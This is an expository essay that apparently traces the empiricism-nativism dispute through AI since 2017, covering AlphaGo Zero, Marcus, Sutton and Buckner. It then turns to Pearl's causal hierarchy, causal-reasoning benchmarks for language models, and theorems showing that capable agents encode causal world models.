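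Even if a network perfectly implemented a symbol system, that would matter to the dispute between Hume and his critics. Fodor thought that a mind needs a language of thought before it can learn anything. Llama 3 began with random weights and learned from text to use something like variables. If that counts as implementing symbols, a learner with a general method can build them. This supports much of Hume's side, but not the view that association alone is enough, because a transformer has built-in ways of comparing the words in a passage and its training corrects errors.

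Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a guarantee is harder to meet. The networks of 2018 failed where those of 2023 succeeded, so being a network does not guarantee systematicity. If people are systematic without exception, someone has to show that any ordinary child's experience would make a network systematic, not just that some training can. Results from language models cannot show this, because the models read far more than any child hears.

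## Since 2017: the dispute over blank slates and built-in knowledge

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned the board game Go without studying any human games. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than their opponent. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, had trained partly on the moves of human experts before beating the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero had started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. Aristotle had compared the mind to a wax tablet, and people now mostly associate the image with Locke and Hume. AlphaGo Zero became a new example in the old argument over how much a mind has to start with.

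### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. Given a board position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and a number between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player whose turn it is will win. For each move in training, the search uses these numbers to try out 1,600 lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far, but also gives some chance to moves it has rarely tried. The more often the search has tried a move, the more likely the program is to play it.

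The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the training depends on this. The program plays a whole game against itself, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the following quantity for positions from recent games:

(result − predicted result)² − sum over moves of (search probability × log of network probability)

There is also a small penalty for large weights. The result is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so if the network predicted 0.4 for a player who went on to win, the first part is 0.6², or 0.36. The second part works like the training of a language model, with the search's probabilities in place of the word that came next. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.2 and the search gave it 0.6, training pushes the score for that move up in proportion to the difference, 0.4. As the network improves, the search gets stronger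 and gives it better moves to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and played randomly. After three hours of training it mostly tried to capture stones, as human beginners do. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days and 4.9 million games against itself it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days, on 29 million games, and won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The program rediscovered professionals' standard corner sequences, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned "ladders", long chains of threatened captures that people are taught in their first lessons, surprisingly late.

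DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in their announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, that the self-taught program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

### What the programmers had built in

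The researchers listed the knowledge of Go they had given the program. It had the exact rules, including which moves were legal and how to score a finished game. The network's input had the shape of the board. The program also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value, which gave it several training examples for each position, and it treated the two colours as interchangeable. The researchers said it used no other knowledge of the game.

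Marcus replied in 2018 that a program with all this was no blank slate. He wrote cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate representations, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be very small, perhaps only a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. Marcus argued that none of the three was zero in AlphaGo Zero. The tree of possible moves that the search explores contributes to both *a* and *r*. He counted the board and the rules under *r*, and the handling of rotations as a mixture of *a* and *k*. The network also treated every small patch of the board alike, as vision networks do with images. Fan Hui, the European Go champion whom the first AlphaGo had beaten, was one of the 17 people who wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper.

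DeepMind's own measurements support Marcus's point about search. With search, the trained program had a rating of 5,185, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Without it, the same network had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo of 2015. The network's design also mattered, since a newer kind of network was rated more than 600 points higher than an older kind trained on the same set of games. But the researchers had taken the newer design from image recognition, so this gain came from structure that is not specific to Go.

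Marcus also compared AlphaGo Zero with a 2015 DeepMind program that had learned Atari video games from the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. That program was closer to a blank slate because it had no built-in rules or tree search. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go, failed and not reported the result. He had no evidence for this, though it is reasonable to doubt that the program would have played Go well.

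Marcus also complained that AlphaGo Zero was more specialised than any person. People can learn the rules of a new game, play on a smaller board or try to lose, whereas AlphaGo Zero depended on programmers to put in the rules and would need new training for a different board. DeepMind later answered part of this objection. AlphaZero used one algorithm and one network design for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. MuZero, published in 2020, learned to predict the consequences of moves instead of looking them up in the rules. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and also played Atari games very well. Both programs kept the tree search, so Marcus was right that they were not blank, but they needed less knowledge of each game than he had supposed.

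Marcus thought AI needed more general built-in structure. In a debate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun two weeks before the AlphaGo Zero announcement, he had proposed ten candidates, including representations of objects, sets and places, operations on variables, and a capacity to weigh costs against benefits. LeCun answered that none of them needed to be innate. Marcus pointed out that LeCun was famous for networks that treat every patch of an image alike, and that in 1989 LeCun had defended this design as a way to build in prior knowledge of the task. Marcus admitted that his case for built-in structure was weaker than his criticism, because nobody had systematically tested which built-in knowledge helps across many kinds of problem.

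### Why every learner needs a bias

Marcus supported his claim that *a* could not be exactly zero with a mathematical result now called the no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in 1996.

Suppose three switches somehow control a lamp. Each switch is up or down, so there are eight possible settings, and a learner has seen six of them. The lamp was on in the three settings where the first switch was up, and off in the three where it was down. The learner has not seen all three switches up, or all three down. Two unseen settings, each with the lamp on or off, leave four possibilities:

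| How the lamp is wired | All up | All down | Score if the learner guesses on, off | Score if the learner guesses off, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first switch controls it | on | off | 2 | 0 |
| The same, but three switches up cut the power | off | off | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but three switches down turn on a night light | on | on | 1 | 1 |
| Both exceptions | off | on | 0 | 2 |

All four possibilities fit the six observations. A learner who trusts the pattern guesses "on, off", and one who bets against it guesses "off, on". Averaged over the four possibilities, each gets one of the two unseen settings right, and so does someone who tosses a coin. Wolpert proved in general that if every way of filling in the unseen cases counts equally, no learning method does better on them, on average, than any other.

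This is formally similar to Hume's problem of induction, since the cases a learner has seen do not determine the next one. But the theorem assumes, as Hume did not, that all four wirings are equally likely, in which case past cases would carry no information about new ones. Nearly everyone would bet on the first wiring, and the obvious defence is that simple patterns have usually held before, which is the circular argument that Hume rejected.

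A learner therefore needs an inductive bias to do better than chance, but the theorem doesn't show which one to choose. An innate theory of electrical wiring would be one such bias, and Hume's custom is another. Programmers often use very general biases. Marcus quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who observed that neural networks assume continuity, meaning that small changes in the input mostly make small changes in the output, while some other methods assume that similar cases have similar outcomes. The theorem leaves open whether a good bias has to be about a particular subject.

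### Sutton's case for general methods

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a well-known case for building as little knowledge as possible into AI systems in his 2019 blog post *The Bitter Lesson*, drawing on seventy years of AI research. Researchers had repeatedly programmed what they knew about a subject into their systems. This helped for a while, but then search and learning, general methods that could use more computing power, overtook those systems.

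AlphaGo Zero combines learning with tree search. Sutton could count the search as a general method, while Marcus counted it as innate machinery. They disagreed only about whether a method of looking ahead is the kind of innate machinery nativists had in mind, not about how the program worked.

In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) argues that Sutton's lesson is to choose designs that turn extra computing power into better results. He rejects the interpretation of some readers, who took Sutton to mean that nobody needs to design anything and that enough data and computation will produce general intelligence. Buckner's reading is more plausible, since two designs given the same data and computing power can perform very differently, as the comparison of networks for Go showed.

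Language models seem to support Sutton's view, because they contain no hand-written grammar and improved greatly with more data and computation. But he does not regard their training as a model of how animals learn. In a September 2025 podcast interview, which Rothschild quotes, he said that "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature" and that squirrels don't go to school. A squirrel has to learn by trying things and seeing what happens, because nobody shows it the right answer.

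Rothschild agrees that animals are not given labelled examples in nature, but argues that they can make their own by predicting what they will sense next and then checking the prediction against what they do sense. Sutton himself helped to show that dopamine signals in the brains of mammals track the difference between expected and actual reward, much as a game-playing program corrects its estimate of a position. AlphaGo Zero also made its own examples, learning from moves chosen by its search instead of being told the best move. This seems a good answer if Sutton meant that animals cannot learn by correcting predictions. It is a weaker defence of language models, which avoid hand-written rules but still get nearly all their material from human knowledge, because their examples come from text that people wrote.

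### Does deep learning support empiricism?

*Empiricism in the foundations of cognition* (Childers, Hvorecký and Majer, 2021) describes three cases in which empiricists proposed that a mind or machine learns from its input alone, then added structure when critics pointed to something it could not learn that way. The philosopher W. V. Quine tried to explain language by conditioning, but allowed for an innate sense of which things are similar after Chomsky attacked this account. Designers of early neural networks added special modules when simple networks could not handle structured problems. Designers of deep networks now add what engineers call priors, settings fixed before training that favour some solutions. The paper argues that the more priors a system needs, the less it deserves to be called empiricist. It favours combining networks with explicit models of the world, and compares this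 to Kant's view that the mind brings its own categories to experience.

They add that networks learn differently from people. By their account, the Go program needed the equivalent of about 200,000 years of human play. They also describe a 2019 experiment in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures of one kind of thing, such as animals, in ways people could not see, adding features that a network uses to recognise another kind, such as planes. Ilyas's team labelled these pictures "plane" and trained a new network on them. It learned to recognise ordinary pictures of planes, though to a human eye it had been shown only animals. Networks can evidently rely on image features that mean nothing to people.

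Later work has weakened some of these claims. Childers and colleagues wrote that carrying a skill from one board game to another was virtually impossible for such systems, and that deep networks had not been observed to learn general rules from examples. Since then, researchers have found something like variables inside trained networks, and a single language model can now write programs, translate and solve mathematical problems. The hidden features in pictures are still a good reason not to assume that people learn as networks do. But they are not evidence against empiricism as a view of where knowledge comes from, because the network found those features in its input. Childers and colleagues similarly concede that needing enormous numbers of examples is no objection to empiricism in general, though it makes empiricism less attractive as an account of people.

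Their remaining argument, about the name, works against an empiricist who says that the mind begins with nothing. Hume gave the mind principles of association, a memory and an imagination, so by this standard he would not be an empiricist either.

### Buckner's faculties and Hume's imagination

Buckner wants a definition of empiricism that Hume would satisfy. His "origin empiricism" allows innate faculties as long as they are domain-general. He also loosens Hume's copy principle. Simple concepts need not be copies of impressions, but they must come from impressions through general-purpose transformations, not ones designed for particular subjects such as faces or animals. He proposes building machines from modules that perform the functions philosophers assigned to perception, memory, imagination, attention, reflection and sympathy, with no innate ideas in any of them.

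On this view, AlphaGo Zero's search is acceptable if it would work equally well in many other domains, but adjusting the network's layers specially for Go would be more suspect. Building in the assumption that every patch of an image should be treated alike is also acceptable, because the same design works on non-spatial data. Buckner contrasts this assumption with Descartes and Leibniz's view that innate ideas contained practically all of Euclid's geometry. The network's assumption implies far less about space and applies far more widely.

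The difficulty is that "general" comes in degrees. Looking ahead through a tree of moves suits any game in which players take turns and can see the whole board. Marcus notes that it helped little in the Atari games, where short-term tactics were enough. Buckner acknowledges that the distinction depends on how one counts kinds of input, but gives no rule for counting them.

His view also faces an objection from Jerry Fodor. In *Hume Variations* (2003), Fodor listed abilities that rational thought requires and that he believed empiricists could not explain. A thinker has to think of an example of a general category and combine simpler ideas into a new one, such as a unicorn. A thinker also has to decide what to do in an unfamiliar situation by imagining the consequences, and to distinguish thoughts that merely cause one another from thoughts whose meanings are connected. Hume assigned all these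 tasks to the imagination but never explained how it does them, and he even called the ability to find the right example "magical".

In *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, a February 2022 blog post, Buckner replies that engineers have now built parts of the imagination. His main example is a design with two networks that train against each other. One produces pictures from lists of numbers, and the other tries to tell them apart from real photographs. After training, a random list gives a realistic face that belongs to nobody. Changing the numbers in a particular direction can turn the head, and adding or subtracting lists can combine features that never occurred together in the training pictures. Buckner also gave some of Hume's own examples, including winged horses and fiery dragons, to an early program that makes pictures from written descriptions. The pictures were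 dreamlike, but he could recognise what he had asked for. Current image generators do this far better.

This answers half of Fodor's list, because it shows that a mechanism can produce examples and new combinations without innate ideas of faces or horses. For imagining consequences, Buckner points to a DeepMind system that simulates possible futures before it acts. He offers no worked example for telling causes from connections of meaning. The pictures are also incomplete as an account of Hume's imagination, because the person who typed "winged horses" chose the combination. In Hume's example, when a man says that all triangles have equal angles, a triangle with unequal angles has to occur to him without anyone asking for it. A language model that produces a counterexample halfway through an argument comes closer to that than an image generator does.

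Fodor denied that an empiricist mechanism for abilities such as imagination was possible, and Buckner uses today's networks as evidence that it is. He does not claim that these networks have minds, and none of this shows that people imagine things in the same way.

### Rothschild's new associationism

Rothschild, writing in June 2026, defends a different part of Hume's legacy. He argues that AI supports associationism as an account of how a mind learns, whatever ideas it starts with. His conclusions about people depend on AI systems turning out to be good models of human learning.

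Rothschild's evidence is that engineers kept finding ways to turn very different problems into supervised learning. To train the usual kind of image generator, they add random noise to a picture and have a network predict the noise, which they know because they added it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it little by little until a new picture appears. Engineers likewise turned language into the problem of predicting missing words, and game-playing into the problem of predicting who will win. In each case small corrections to the weights reduce an error, much as in Rescorla and Wagner's rule for conditioning.

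He thinks this supports the associationists' beliefs that one kind of learning works across very different subjects and that it proceeds by gradual correction. A Bayesian could also say that all learning follows one pattern, updating the probabilities of hypotheses. But someone has to supply a new set of hypotheses for each subject, while the method for adjusting a network's weights stays the same.

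Rothschild limits his conclusion in three ways. First, the trained system need not work by association, even if its training did. Second, today's networks depend on designs that no associationist foresaw, such as the transformer, or the step-by-step removal of noise, which has no counterpart in training. Third, and here he differs from Buckner, a learning method that applies to all subjects can still work together with inborn biases about particular ones, such as number, space or other people's intentions, and success in AI does not show that humans lack these biases. But he says this success removes the old argument, which he traces to Plato and finds again in Fodor, that ideas must be innate because nobody can explain how anyone could learn them.

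The third limit matters most for the dispute with nativists, because someone could accept everything Rothschild says about learning and still agree with Marcus about babies. The second limit makes his associationism a rather modest claim, because much of what distinguishes a good network from a bad one lies in the design around the shared learning method.

### What the labels tell us

The labels "empiricist" and "rationalist" are poor guides to what researchers build. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who described the first artificial neural networks in 1943, idolised Leibniz, according to Buckner. Their work inspired both Rosenblatt's empiricist perceptron and the design of the ordinary digital computer. Kunihiko Fukushima based his layered vision networks on anatomical research and saw himself as an empiricist, but Marcus cites the same kind of design as a triumph of innate structure.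 Chomsky once proposed many innate grammatical principles but now proposes perhaps one, a rule for joining pieces of structure, and has allowed that it may be useful outside language.

Bayesian models are especially hard to assign to either side of the dispute. Both sides could claim or disown the grammar learner that Amy Perfors and her colleagues built. It looked like a reply to Chomsky, but the linguist Norbert Hornstein objected that they had given it a set of possible grammars richer than what Chomsky's followers usually assume to be innate.

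The labels do indicate where a researcher looks for ideas. Nativists such as Marcus study what infants can do and want to write some of it into machines as explicit symbols and rules. Empiricists in AI look more to the wiring of the brain and build their assumptions into the structure of a network. A researcher's employer matters less. Richard Evans, Silver's colleague at DeepMind, took formal axioms about space from Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* and proposed adding them to neural networks.

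The two sides are close once they define "innate". Marcus uses the word for whatever a creature has independently of learning, and Buckner takes it to mean at least "not learned". Both accept that people learn most of what they know. Marcus's emphasis on innate learning mechanisms also fits Buckner's view, so they differ mainly over how specialised these mechanisms are and whether any contain ideas from the start.

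Whether human beings have built-in knowledge is a question about biology. Marcus cites experiments suggesting that newborn chicks recognise faces, and that human fetuses late in pregnancy respond differently to face-like patterns when they are upright and when they are upside down. Buckner answers that other laboratories have failed to replicate several well-known results about infants, and that genes more probably specify general patterns of wiring than pieces of knowledge. Some people try to end the argument by calling evolution a kind of learning. Marcus rightly rejects this, because on that definition Plato as well as Locke would have believed that all knowledge is learned.

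Whether a language model is a blank slate depends on when one asks. Before training, it has a general design and random weights. By the time a user starts a conversation, its weights already contain what it has learned about grammar, objects and people. A critic who compares a chatbot's quick grasp of a new word with a child's, or its slow training with a child's few years of listening, has to choose which of these two starting points corresponds to birth.

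Current language models can reason about many of the things on Marcus's list even though programmers did not build in a representation of each, and this favours LeCun's position. But the models learned from sentences written by people who already divided the world into objects, places and sets. If humans owe those divisions to their innate endowment, the models have acquired them indirectly. AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but it played on a grid with fixed rules. The harder case for an empiricist is a machine that starts with general methods and has to find objects and places in its own sensory input, with no human text to learn from.

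## Since 2018: whether learning from patterns can reveal causes

A machine that learned to pick out objects and places from its own sensory input would still have to learn which things cause others. Judea Pearl argues that it could never do this just by finding patterns. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorted causal questions into three levels, which he calls association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining).

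Seeing is about what one observation tells us about another. A shop's records may show that customers who buy toothpaste often buy floss too. Doing is about what would happen if someone changed something, such as the price of toothpaste. Old sales figures may not answer this, because the shop may have raised the price for a reason that also affected sales, such as a shortage. Imagining is about what would have happened if something had been different, as when someone whose headache has stopped wonders whether it would have stopped without the aspirin. Statisticians write P(y | x) for the probability of y when they observe x. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when somebody sets x.

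Pearl holds that nobody can answer a question at one level using only information from the levels below it. He put almost all machine learning at the lowest level, and thought that neither more data nor a cleverer training target would move it to a higher level.

### A drug that seems to do harm

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors gave a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

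| | Took the drug | Recovered with it | Did not take it | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered less often than those who didn't. A network trained to predict recovery from whether a patient took the drug would learn this pattern, and would correctly predict a lower chance of recovery for someone already taking it. But the drug helps both very ill and less ill patients. It looks harmful only because most of the people who got it were very ill.

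To find out what would happen if everyone took the drug, we have to weight each group by its share of all patients, not its share of those who took the drug:

- everyone takes it: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%
- no one takes it: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%

Pearl gives this calculation as a formula:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = sum over severities of P(recovery | drug, severity) × P(severity)

Patterns in the data don't answer the question on their own. All the numbers on the right side of the formula come from the records, but the formula is correct only if severity, and nothing else, affected both the treatment and the recovery.

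The same table also fits a different story, in which doctors toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, and the drug makes the illness worse. The illness becomes severe in 80% of the people who take the drug and 20% of those who don't. In this story, 58% would recover if everyone took the drug and 72% if no one did. Data from a million more patients wouldn't help to choose between the stories, because both predict the same table.

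In a real hospital we could ask whether the staff noted the severity before or after treatment. The answer would rule out one of the stories, but it isn't in the numbers. Even then, something nobody recorded, such as the patients' age, might have affected both the treatment and the recovery. Pearl points out that data of this kind can neither confirm nor refute the assumptions behind his formula.

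A trial that assigns the drug by coin flip avoids the problem, because neither severity nor age affects who gets it. If the first story is true, about 70% of patients will recover with the drug and 60% without it.

A woman who took the drug and recovered still can't learn from the trial whether she would have recovered anyway. The drug may cure 10 patients in every 100 and harm none, so that 60 of the 70 who recover with it would have recovered without it. Or it may cure 35 and stop 25 others from recovering, so that only 35 of the 70 would have recovered without it. Both possibilities fit the trial's results, including the separate results for severe and mild cases.

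### Does the charge reach Hume?

In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) opposed a view he called radical empiricism. He had heard a lecturer say that all knowledge comes from observed data, which people get from their own senses or inherit through culture and genes, and nobody in the audience seemed to find this controversial. Pearl traced the view to the empiricist philosophers, including Hume, and described its followers as believing that "the secret to rational decisions lies in the data itself".

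His three objections are mostly practical. The first is that learning everything from data is too slow. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, data was scarce and much of it was unreliable, so people had to interpret it using existing models of how epidemics spread. The second is that a machine has to store its knowledge in a form that can answer questions about interventions. The third is that people want answers in terms of cause and effect. He recommends combining data with human-made models of the processes that produce it.

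Pearl accepts that radical empiricism may be a valid account of evolution but calls it "a bad strategy for machine learning research". Hume could accept most of this criticism, which is weaker than Leibniz's claim that some principles can't come from experience at all.

Hume also never limited people to passive observation. Someone following his rules for finding causes would compare severe cases with other severe cases and find that the drug helps. But someone relying on custom alone, who had often seen patients take the drug and die, would come to expect it to kill. Hume's theory explains that expectation better than it explains how the person would correct it.

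Pearl traces the idea of counterfactuals back to Hume and John Stuart Mill. In the *Enquiry*, Hume defines a cause as an object always followed by another, and then adds, as if restating this, that if the first had not existed the second never would have. These are different claims. Even if a falling barometer always came before a storm, the storm would still have come if someone had smashed the barometer. The second claim is closer to what we usually mean by a cause, but Hume doesn't explain how we could get from a habit of expecting one thing after another to knowing what would have happened without the first.

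The remaining part of Pearl's objection concerns where the assumptions come from. Hume would probably say that we know doctors give drugs to sicker patients because we have seen how doctors behave. Pearl himself says that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things. So he and Hume could agree that experience can teach causes if the learner acts, but disagree about how much a machine should be given beforehand. Pearl discussed this with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in emails he posted in 2020 on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice. They considered whether causal reasoning is a special kind of inductive bias within machine learning, or whether machine learning is a supplement to causal inference. Pearl took the second view.

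### Causes that people have already written down

Pearl's argument is harder to apply to language models, because their training data includes reports of experiments. People ran trials of aspirin and wrote that it relieves headaches, so a model can reproduce that claim. The model got this information by predicting text, but the text describes interventions.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) infers from Pearl's levels that any apparent causal reasoning in a model trained only on observations must come from regularities in its training data and not from real understanding. This doesn't follow for language models, because the mathematics applies only to a learner that has nothing but observations of the drug and the recoveries, like the hospital's table, and a language model may also have read the results of the trial.

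Such a model might still only repeat text from its training data. To test whether it can work out a causal answer, researchers have to ask about causes that no text describes.

In 2023 Zhijing Jin and her colleagues built CLadder, a program that produces such questions. It chooses a set of causal links and some probabilities, then turns them into a short story with a yes-or-no question at one of Pearl's three levels. Some stories use made-up words, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-4 got 62.0% right in the original tests, where guessing would get about half right. On questions about interventions, it got 62.8% with the ordinary prompt and 67.5% when the prompt led it through the steps of a formal causal analysis.

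Recent reasoning models often score above 90% on CLadder. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons not to take this as evidence of causal reasoning. Many questions about the average effect of a treatment have nearly the same form, and it is usually enough to compare the first two probabilities and check whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. In the drug example, comparing 58% with 72% would give the wrong answer, but CLadder evidently produces few such questions.

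Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the CLadder questions, and it got 87% right. When they removed the descriptions of causal links and the background conditions, which are needed to derive the answer, the scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models that did well on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test with similar questions.

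They think the models probably learned the patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. They can't confirm this because companies don't publish that data, but they did show that such training can produce high scores. Four open models that started between 52% and 64% all got above 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder questions. A high score on CLadder is therefore hardly any evidence that the leading models can reason about causes, though the models may still be able to.

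Other tests require inferring causes from correlations alone, which is sometimes possible. Suppose a lawn gets wet from rain or from a sprinkler on a timer. Rain and the sprinkler are unrelated overall, but on days when the lawn is wet and the sprinkler has been off, it has probably rained. If two things are unrelated overall but become related when we look only at cases with the same value of a third, the third is probably their common effect. This inference assumes that there are no hidden causes and that the pattern isn't a coincidence, so it doesn't contradict Pearl.

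*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) presents more than 200,000 problems in which a model must decide whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. Language models did poorly on them at first. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, improved the scores of five models by asking one question for each step of a standard algorithm for finding causes. The models were better at carrying out the steps than at choosing them, which fits Pearl's proposal, since people supplied the method.

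Questions about what might have been are harder to mark because no single answer is correct. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 open questions such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" They marked whether each step of an explanation followed from the one before and whether the explanation kept to the imagined situation. GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, with 64.62 out of 100. Models often drifted back to the real world or skipped steps connecting a cause to its effect. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, did the marking, so the ranking may be less reliable than the list of mistakes.

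### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let people predict their positions accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet and weakens with the square of the distance between them. His law also applies to objects other than planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the Newtonian law that explains them.

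A transformer with 109 million weights learned from 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

Then they trained the network a little further, on a small number of correct examples, to predict the force on a planet. A few examples should have been enough if it had learned something like Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. The researchers then gave it examples from thousands of solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched its answers. They did this for five separate samples and got five different formulas, all nonsense. Three didn't include the distance between the planet and the sun. A simple method given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

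Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network relied on separate rules of thumb for different cases. They also gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions and 2% of the forces in five solar systems, and asked for the remaining forces without saying that the numbers were forces. These models' training data certainly covered Newton's law, but most of their answers were poor. This was a small test of models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

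Ellipses predict orbits very well, so the network could do its task without representing forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, used a simpler version of the task to test what would make a transformer learn forces. They gave it positions as continuous numbers instead of sorting them into 7,000 bins, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. When the transformer was given 100 earlier positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost exactly, but when it was given only the last two, it encoded the force almost exactly instead.

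So what the network learned depended on its inductive bias. Limiting it to the last two positions amounts to assuming that the immediate past determines what happens next, which is close to Hume's rule that a cause must be next to its effect in time and space. Newton's gravity breaks the spatial half of that rule, because the sun is far from the planets. The bias is very general, and Liu and colleagues think it supports learning physical laws without building in the physics. But they chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need only two. They also gave the sun the same mass every time, so the network didn't have to discover how the force depends on mass. And the network with the longer memory predicted orbits better, so a researcher who didn't already know about Newton would have had no reason to prefer the one limited to two positions.

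### Learning by acting

A learner that only watches planets cannot move one. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that could do experiments. Each model acted as an agent, meaning it chose an action, saw the result and then chose again.

In the main test, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has fallen, and the agent has to find a fix. It can change about 25 controls and run 15 experiments. In each experiment, it can either measure 400 units as they are or set any of the controls and measure a new batch of 400. The controls have realistic names, but the researchers assigned their effects at random, so the model could not rely on what it had read about greenhouses. The agent passes if its fix achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and its explanation of the causes is mostly right.

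GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models passed in fewer than 4%. In some cases, as in the drug example, the correlation points the wrong way, and the agent has to move a control in the direction that looks harmful in the records. Astra found a working fix for 56% of these cases, but for only 6% of the systems that had two independent faults.

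Many of the same models did much better when they got a specific causal question and only had to gather the evidence. Nine of 17 scored at least 96% on simple yes-or-no questions of this kind with at least one version of the agent. They struggled mostly with deciding what to try. Astra and Sol tested a control that mattered in over 90% of cases, but found a working dose or combination in only about half. Limited memory was also part of the problem, because the agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Astra could see its full history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%.

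Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple procedure for comparison. It measures the system once, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the output, and tests them in that order. It found a working fix in 51% of cases, against 53% for Astra. The procedure is close to what Hume recommended, which was to let past association suggest a cause and then check it by experiment. But it couldn't explain the causes well, and it failed when there were two faults.

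### What a capable agent must encode

An agent that was good at dealing with changes would have to know about causes in some sense. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts a thermostat, which keeps a room at the right temperature only as long as the heating works in the usual way, with an agent that would still succeed if someone rewired the system.

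Their proof shows how to work out causal facts from an agent's choices. Suppose a doctor has one treatment that works only for infected patients and another that works only for the rest, and cannot test anyone. We want to know how often contaminated water causes infection. We tell the doctor what share of patients have had a vaccine that always prevents infection, and that all the others have drunk the water. If the doctor switches treatments when that share reaches a third, half of all patients must be infected at that point, because the two treatments then work equally often. All the infected patients are among the two thirds without the vaccine, so the water infects three quarters of those who drink it. The doctor must have relied on this rate to choose well.

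Richens and Everitt proved that for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, the best choices under every such change determine all the causal links that matter to the result. Choices that are only nearly the best determine the links approximately. The theorem holds no matter how the agent came to choose well.

Pearl can welcome the theorem, because it implies that a learner can't cope with every intervention unless its training data is enough to work out the causes. The theorem gives less support to his proposal that people should supply the causal model, because an agent that learned entirely from its own experiments would satisfy the theorem as well as one that Pearl had programmed.

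Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that pursue goals with several steps. It concerns P, the probability that an action in one situation leads to another. The agent must be able to achieve any goal of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Someone who sees only its choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

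√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 50%, n is 51 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 10 percentage points. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the error is at most about 14 points. One can get the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two goals. For example, it could aim for a lever to open a door at most k times in 50 pulls, or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches goals gives its estimate of how often the door will open.

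Agents that care only about the next step don't need to know any of this. Richens and colleagues constructed one that makes the best choice whatever the probabilities are. They also point out that their theorem requires less causal knowledge than the one from 2024. If two things always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, as long as nobody interferes with them separately.

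Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that can't see everything and that sometimes choose at random. The 2024 theorem covered only decisions that don't affect the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026).

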